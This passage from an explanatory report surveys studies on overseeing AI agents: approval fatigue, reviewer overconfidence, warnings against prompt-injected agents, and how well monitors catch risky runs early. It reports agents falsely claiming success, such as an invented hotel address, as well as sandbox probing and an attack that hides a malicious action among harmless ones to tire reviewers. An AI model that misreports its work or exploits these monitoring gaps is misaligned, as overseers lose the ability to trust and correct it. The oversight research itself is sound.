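Real reviewers would probably do worse than these volunteers because violations are much rarer in practice. Someone who finds a problem in every second request has good reason to keep looking. Even with the least detailed screen, the volunteers refused 45% of the violations, more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers refused, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare. Their volunteers were unpaid, and the researchers treat the analysis as exploratory.

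### Confidence without detection

Reviewers often don't know that they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how 36 people who knew Python worked with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could find the defect by reading the code closely or running their own tests.

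Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking a reviewer "Are you sure?" would have done little good. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the overall fix rate was no different before a visible failure than after one. The effect is plausible but needs a larger study.

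The effect of feedback may last longer. After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done, and their success rate on hidden defects rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. Practice could explain some of that gain.

A clearer record of the agent's work can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI. In one case, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two.

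The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, it gives designers a reason to show reviewers evidence they can check, such as the cart itself, alongside the agent's description of what it did.

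### Warnings that interrupt

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether warnings help when an attacker has taken control of the agent. They had 303 people do everyday and professional tasks with compromised agents. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé made the agent favor that candidate. Afterward, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

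With a single notice at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed something. This rose to 20.0% with a reminder that stayed on the screen and 25.0% with alerts that interrupted the work. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the three groups, so the exact differences are somewhat uncertain. The share who could correctly describe the attack rose from 2.7% with the notice to 17.2% with the interrupting alerts.

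Interruptions worked better when checking was easy. In a web search task, the share of people who noticed something rose from 9.8% with the notice to 50% with the alerts. In an email task, where checking took more effort, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. The email to Dana is more like the second task, because the manager would have to open the file and work out where its contents came from.

Reminders and alerts also often led participants who missed the attack to trust the agent more, apparently because they took the warnings as evidence that the system was well protected.

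### Would fewer requests restore attention?

Defenders of per-action approval can reply that these failures come from badly designed approval requests. If software handled the routine actions and showed a person only the few consequential ones, with a clear account of what each would do, the person might read them properly. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) makes the related point that users can oversee agents only if builders deliberately give them workable ways to do it.

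Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works out the case for fewer requests in a simulation. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. After ℓ reviews, the reliability is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)).

With C = 25, the reviewer catches only half of the dangerous actions by the fiftieth review. Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. When the reviewer decided on all 125, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When software decided on the actions it rated least risky and passed the other 64% to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous actions got through, even though the software also made mistakes.

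In the same model, an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the software refers most routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. According to the Singapore Consensus, researchers at Google DeepMind also expect attacks designed to tire reviewers out.

Turan says these results follow from the assumed decline and still need testing on people. Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption of a decline, but not the assumed starting point. The simulated reviewer starts at 100% detection, whereas the testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If a fresh reviewer performs that badly, sending fewer requests per session would at best keep detection near 17%.

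In Yan's small experiment with real people, participants who decided on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones. Those who decided on only the ten actions that a model referred to them, including all seven unwanted ones, blocked 53.9%, so cutting the prompts nearly in half brought no visible gain. But the session took only about 11 minutes, so there was little fatigue to relieve.

The evidence is stronger for explaining requests well. The screens in the study by Hossain and colleagues made a large difference, and Yan's participants, who read plain-language descriptions of each action, blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four arrangements. The arrangements that involved a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions,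 but people's ability to correct the ones that did occur did not improve as much. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognize that a risky moment needed their judgment.

People can also be useful overseers in some settings. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Hossain and colleagues had participants either do web tasks themselves or watch a recording of an agent doing them and stop it if they disagreed. The sites contained designs meant to steer users into choices they might not want. The researchers report that participants avoided these designs more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone, although their attention narrowed.

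None of these studies tested the arrangement that defenders propose, in which a reviewer receives a few well-explained requests a week for months and almost all of them are legitimate. That reviewer might read each request carefully, having never formed the habit of clicking through dozens a day, but might also stop expecting to find anything wrong. A company could find out by occasionally planting a harmless test request, as Anthropic's vendor did, and recording whether the reviewer refuses it. Telling reviewers what they missed might also help them catch the next one.

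## Whether a monitor can tell in time where a run is heading

A monitor that reads the whole run could make up for a person who approves a bad request without reading it, but only if it raises the alarm before the damage is done. In the office task, the monitor has to raise the alarm after the agent writes customers' phone numbers into report.pdf and before the software sends the file to Dana.

Researchers test monitors on three tasks: judging whether anything went wrong in a finished run, locating the mistake (here, the step that put the phone numbers into the file), and raising an alarm before the email is sent. It is easy to mistake success at one for success at another. Judging a finished run is the easiest, because the record includes the consequences.

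### Finding the mistake in a finished run

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 records of agent runs, averaging 24 steps. No run involves an attacker or a harmful request, so anything that goes wrong is the agent's own doing. In one run, a tool fails to find a hotel's address, and the agent makes one up and tells the user that the lookup succeeded. Language models generated 536 of the runs, 400 of them risky. The researchers reconstructed the other 60 from patterns seen in audits of office agents.

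Strong models judged the finished synthetic runs fairly well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best detection score. Its published results imply that it flagged 350 of the 400 risky runs and 33 of the 136 safe ones, a false alarm rate of 24%.

Locating the risky steps was much harder. The benchmark measures this with an F1 score, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged steps that are correct, with *recall*, the share of risky steps that the monitor finds:

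F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Under *strict* F1, a flagged step is correct only if it is within three steps of a risky one and the monitor identifies the right type of failure. Suppose steps 8 and 19 are risky. A monitor flags steps 3, 10 and 19, but identifies the right type only for step 10. Its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1/2, so its strict F1 is 0.40, or 40 on the benchmark's scale.

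Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the main comparison, scored 36.74 when choosing among twelve types of failure, and 37.93 with its extended reasoning switched off. Trained human evaluators averaged 73.20.

Much of the shortfall comes from having to name the type as well as the position. When only the position counted, the best models scored about 60 and the human evaluators about 90. Position matters most to a manager who just needs to know where to look. But the position score is lenient, because it accepts any answer within three steps either side of the correct one, a window that covers up to 29% of an average run.

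### Recognizing the mistake as it happens

Wang and colleagues also cut each of the 400 risky runs just after its first risky action, and mixed these with 400 beginnings of safe runs. The counts below follow from the scores they published for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | Whole runs | Runs cut short |
|---|---|---|
| Risky runs flagged | 350 of 400 (88%) | 161 of 400 (40%) |
| Safe runs flagged | 33 of 136 (24%) | 26 of 400 (7%) |

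GPT-5.5 did best on the shortened runs, flagging 45% of the risky ones and 13% of the safe ones. So models that recognize most bad runs afterward miss more than half of them at the first mistake. A whole run gives a monitor more chances to spot a problem, because the risky runs contain more than two risky steps on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also flagged fewer runs of both kinds when it saw only the shortened versions, so setting a monitor to flag runs more readily might catch more mistakes but also raise more false alarms.

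Even this test doesn't require the monitor to predict the risky action, because the shortened record already includes it. If that action is sending the email to Dana, the alarm is useful only if the software holds the email while the monitor reads the record.

### Predicting the next few steps

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, tried to get ahead of the risky action. Their system makes a decision before every action, in five steps:

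1. A language model converts the user's task, the latest tool result and the proposed action into lists of numbers.
2. A small neural network combines these with its summary of the run so far. The summary stays the same size however long the run gets.
3. The network predicts what the summary would become if the action went ahead.
4. From this prediction it calculates two scores between 0 and 1. One estimates whether the action would cause harm immediately. The other estimates whether the run is building toward harm, and the system averages it over recent steps so that weak signs can add up.
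5. The software blocks the action if the immediate score reaches a set limit. It holds the action if a combination of both scores reaches another limit, and otherwise lets it through.

The network learned the second score from runs in which the first hazardous action was labeled. The training target was 1 for the step just before that action, about 0.51 for two steps before, about 0.26 for three steps before, and 0 for anything earlier. The network therefore learned to predict the first hazardous action at most three steps ahead.

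In one example, an agent has to replace a vulnerable software component. While it reads an internal vulnerability report and searches the code, the combined score stays below 0.35. When it then proposes to fetch a page from a public software site, the score jumps from 0.007 to 0.921 and the system holds the request. The test set labels this request as the run's first hazardous action, though a programmer might call it routine. The system therefore stopped the action before it was carried out, but gave no warning at any earlier step.

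Lin and colleagues trained the system and set its limits on one test set, SafetyDrift, in which risk accumulates over several steps. They then applied it unchanged to three others, which mostly contain immediate hazards:

| Test set | Risky runs caught | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

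On SafetyDrift, the system intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of risky runs, an average of 3.6 steps ahead. On ASSE-Security it did so in only 34.8%, partly because immediate hazards give little warning.

SafetyDrift's strong results probably rest on very few runs. The detection and false alarm rates for every system tested are multiples of 1/27, which suggests 27 risky runs and 27 safe ones. If so, SafetyDrift's true detection rate could be as low as 81%, and its true false alarm rate as high as 19%. Its average lead of 3.6 steps is also longer than the three steps the network learned to look ahead, so some of its early stops must have come at steps that the training method would have marked as harmless.

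DreamGuard has a clearer advantage in speed. It takes about 25 milliseconds per action, while two competing systems that reason with a full language model usually took between five and eight seconds. If an agent acts every ten seconds, a warning 3.6 steps ahead leaves 36 seconds. A person could hardly use that unaided, so the software has to pause the run itself and then call someone.

In a live test, an agent handled 35 of 48 dangerous cases safely with DreamGuard, compared with 9 without any guard. It completed 47 of 52 harmless tasks with DreamGuard and 49 without a guard. Each run could last at most six steps.

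### A sign of risk is not yet a bad run

An alarm can also come too early. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) stopped recorded runs at two points, when information about a risk first appeared and just before the agent acted on it, and had 20 models choose the next step. In one case, a user asks an agent to turn off devices in a home. At the first point, the agent has only the request and should realize that some devices may need to stay on. By the second, it has a list of devices that includes the refrigerator and a security camera.

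A monitor faces the same trade-off. At the first point, it has plenty of time to intervene, but the agent may still check the list and spare the refrigerator. At the second, the monitor can compare the proposed action with the list, but it has only one step left in which to intervene.

The test measured what agents did next rather than what a monitor would have decided, and its main results combine 947 early stopping points with 302 late ones. The results therefore give only a rough idea of how many early alarms would be unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 16.9% of cases, so a monitor that paused it at every stopping point would have interrupted a safe action about five times in six.

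The five most capable models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of cases when they could do what the user asked without causing the harm, and in 26.8% to 40.0% when they could not. A monitor would therefore raise fewer false alarms if it checked whether a safe way to finish the task remained, instead of reacting to every mention of something sensitive.

The agent's written reasoning is of limited help to a monitor. Shang and colleagues examined 447 unsafe actions in cases that the researchers had changed to affect more people or to remove a chance to review the action. In 344 of them, the reasoning either ignored the risky detail or mentioned it as an ordinary fact, so a monitor that searched the reasoning for expressions of concern would have missed those actions.

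Removing the chance of review also made agents less careful, and 45 of 86 previously safe responses became unsafe. In one of these cases, the user authorized sharing a customer file in advance and then became unavailable, so part of the change may come from agents simply following instructions. The result is still a bad sign for runs that continue overnight with nobody available.

### Setting a limit on accepted failures

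Any monitor that produces a score needs a cutoff. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, choose theirs from past runs that someone has audited, using a statistical method called *conformal risk control*. They give each step a risk score from 0 to 1 and combine the scores as

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_T),

where T is the number of steps. Kaptein and colleagues combine their rules with the same formula. If S is at or below the cutoff, the system accepts the run. Otherwise it intervenes, for example by trying another tool or asking a person.

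To test a possible cutoff, count the audited runs that it would have accepted even though they failed. Call this number k. With n audited runs and a limit of α, the cutoff is permissible if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the next run is also an accepted failure. With 200 audited runs and a limit of 5%, the cutoff may allow at most nine accepted failures, because nine gives (9 + 1)/201, or 4.98%, while ten would give (10 + 1)/201, or 5.47%. The system can use the most permissive cutoff that stays within the limit.

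This guarantees that the next run has at most a 5% chance of being both accepted and a failure. The failure rate among accepted runs can be higher. If a system accepts 20 of 100 runs and five of those 20 fail, it meets the 5% limit even though a quarter of the runs it accepted failed.

Strict limits also require many audited runs. Even if the cutoff accepts no failures, the formula requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ α. A limit of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 audited runs, which would mean auditing nearly 2,000 days of activity if each run lasted two days.

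The guarantee holds only if the next run comes from the same mix as the audited ones. If a search tool starts returning worse results, or users bring harder tasks, a score that used to indicate a sound run may no longer do so. Opoku and Banahene tested this with a simple agent that answered questions from retrieved passages, and made retrieval harder partway through. With a fixed cutoff, the share of accepted failures reached 22.9%, above their limit of 8%.

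The paper's full method gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones, and becomes more cautious when few do. It intervened on 86.4% of tasks and accepted the other 13.6%. It reduced accepted failures to 5.5% of all tasks, but by the paper's definition of risk, that means about 40% of the accepted tasks had failed. The test conditions were deliberately harsh, with retrieval failing in 91% of tasks after the change.

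### Putting the evidence into the agent

A developer can also use evidence from the whole run to change what the agent does next, without raising an alarm. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) do this to defend against a malicious user who spreads a harmful request over several turns.

In the ReDiR system, the agent's own model reads the run twice before each action. The first time, a small add-on compresses the evidence about safety into eight lists of numbers. The second time, the model receives these lists along with the usual text and chooses its action. To train the add-on, the researchers stated each harmful task openly to the same model and collected its safe responses. The add-on then learned to make the model give those responses when the evidence was scattered across the run.

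They tested ReDiR on three small open models with 365 harmful tasks:

| Defense | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2% to 65.8% |
| MAGE, the best rival | 20.3% to 34.2% |
| ReDiR | 0.0% to 7.9% |

The 365 tasks include 55 that the researchers had used in training. On 295 tasks with tools that were new to ReDiR, at most 6.8% succeeded, so the result doesn't depend on ReDiR having seen the tools before. ReDiR caused no unnecessary refusals in 50 harmless tasks, though the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

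Attacks that planted instructions in tool results succeeded 0.5% to 1.2% of the time under MAGE, which keeps a separate memory of safety evidence, and 3.5% to 13.1% of the time under ReDiR. But MAGE also caused agents to finish less of their legitimate work.

ReDiR needs access to the model's internal workings, so a company that rents a model over the internet could not use it. Its main tests involve a user with a harmful goal. An agent that makes its own mistakes on a harmless task, as in HINTBench, leaves different evidence, which ReDiR might not detect.

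### When most alarms are false

These benchmarks contain far more bad runs than a company would expect to see. In HINTBench, about 72% of runs are risky. Suppose instead that 1 run in 1,000 is bad, and that a monitor catches 90% of bad runs and flags 2% of good ones. In 100,000 runs:

- 100 are bad, and the monitor catches 90 of them;
- 99,900 are good, and the monitor flags 1,998 of them;
- the monitor raises 2,088 alarms, of which 90, or 4.3%, are real.

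A reviewer would see about 22 false alarms for each real one. Applying the benchmark results to the same mix of runs gives worse figures:

| Monitor and test | Bad runs caught | Good runs flagged | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor in the example | 90% | 2% | 22 |
| DreamGuard on SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 38 |
| DreamGuard on ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 127 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whole HINTBench runs | 87.5% | 24.3% | 277 |
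| DreamGuard on AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 382 |

The false alarm rate matters most here. If the monitor in the example caught every bad run, the share of its alarms that were real would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%. For half of its alarms to be real, it would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 good runs.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption. If 1 run in 50 were bad, nearly half of the example monitor's alarms would be real. A monitor that raises too many false alarms to be useful with a reliable agent could therefore still be useful with an unreliable one.

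Even if only 4.3% of alarms are real, they are useful, because a flagged run is 43 times as likely to be bad as an average one. If a second check of the flagged runs had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 81 real alarms and about 40 false ones would remain, so about two thirds would be real. But two models reading the same record would probably share some mistakes, and a second check can also dismiss real alarms, as the second stage of auto mode's reviewer did.

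### What a pause costs

Whether 22 false alarms are too many depends on what each one costs. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm that a pause would prevent, and C the cost of pausing and checking. The pause is worthwhile on average if

p × H > C.

With p = 0.043, the harm prevented has to be at least 23 times the loss from the pause for pausing to be worthwhile. If each alarm takes someone 15 minutes to check, people spend nearly six hours checking alarms for each bad run the monitor catches. That would be time well spent if it kept customers' phone numbers from leaving the company, but not if it only prevented a badly formatted report.

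The delay caused by an alarm can do more harm than the work of checking it. An alarm at midnight may stop a good run until morning, and a deadline may pass. A pause can also leave work half done, as with the traveler whose agent had cancelled one ticket but not yet bought another. People who dismiss 22 false alarms in a row may also dismiss the next alarm without reading it.

A developer can reduce these problems by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. After a weak alarm, the software could let the agent keep reading files and writing drafts, and hold only irreversible actions. In the office task, the agent could finish the report overnight while the email waited for the manager. A strong alarm, such as one about an agent looking for a way out of its sandbox, would justify pausing the whole session, as OpenAI's monitor does.

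### From tens of steps to several days

An agent that acts every ten seconds takes about 5,000 actions in 14 hours. That is more than 200 times the length of an average HINTBench run, so the benchmark's results don't directly apply to runs that long.

False alarms add up over a long run, as they do with auto mode's reviewer. Suppose a monitor flags 2% of good stretches of 24 steps, and that its errors are independent. A good run of 5,000 steps contains about 208 such stretches, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

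1 − 0.98²⁰⁸ ≈ 0.985.

Nearly every good run would trigger at least one false alarm, and the average would be about four. Even if the errors cluster, the false alarm rate from a short test doesn't apply to a long run.

Cutoffs have the same problem. The formula Opoku and Banahene use gives a total of 0.21 for 24 steps with a risk score of 0.01 each, and 0.99 for 500 such steps, so a cutoff chosen on short runs would reject almost every long one. Lin and colleagues set DreamGuard's limits from the highest score in each safe run, and the highest of 5,000 scores will tend to exceed the highest of ten. Developers would have to set these limits again using long runs, which are expensive to audit.

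Memory is also harder to manage. ReDiR rereads the run before every action, so the total reading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, unless the software can reuse earlier work. DreamGuard avoids this by keeping a fixed-size summary, but the summary has less room for details from the first hour as the run continues.

Short tests are still useful to developers because the evidence of trouble in a long run may fit into a short stretch, as it did when OpenAI's model looked for a way around its sandbox. A company could apply a monitor to overlapping stretches of a long run and use tests such as HINTBench to roughly estimate its accuracy on each.

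This approach would miss evidence that is far apart in time, such as an agent reading customer records on Monday and emailing them on Thursday. Path rules could cover some of these cases, but not relational violations.

The hardest case may be an agent whose understanding of the task gradually shifts. An agent asked to report on customers who left might begin to study why they left, then draft offers to win them back, and finally prepare to send the offers. Each stage would seem to follow sensibly from the one before, so a monitor would have to compare the current work with the original instruction. The runs in these benchmarks are too short to show how well a monitor would do that several days into a run.
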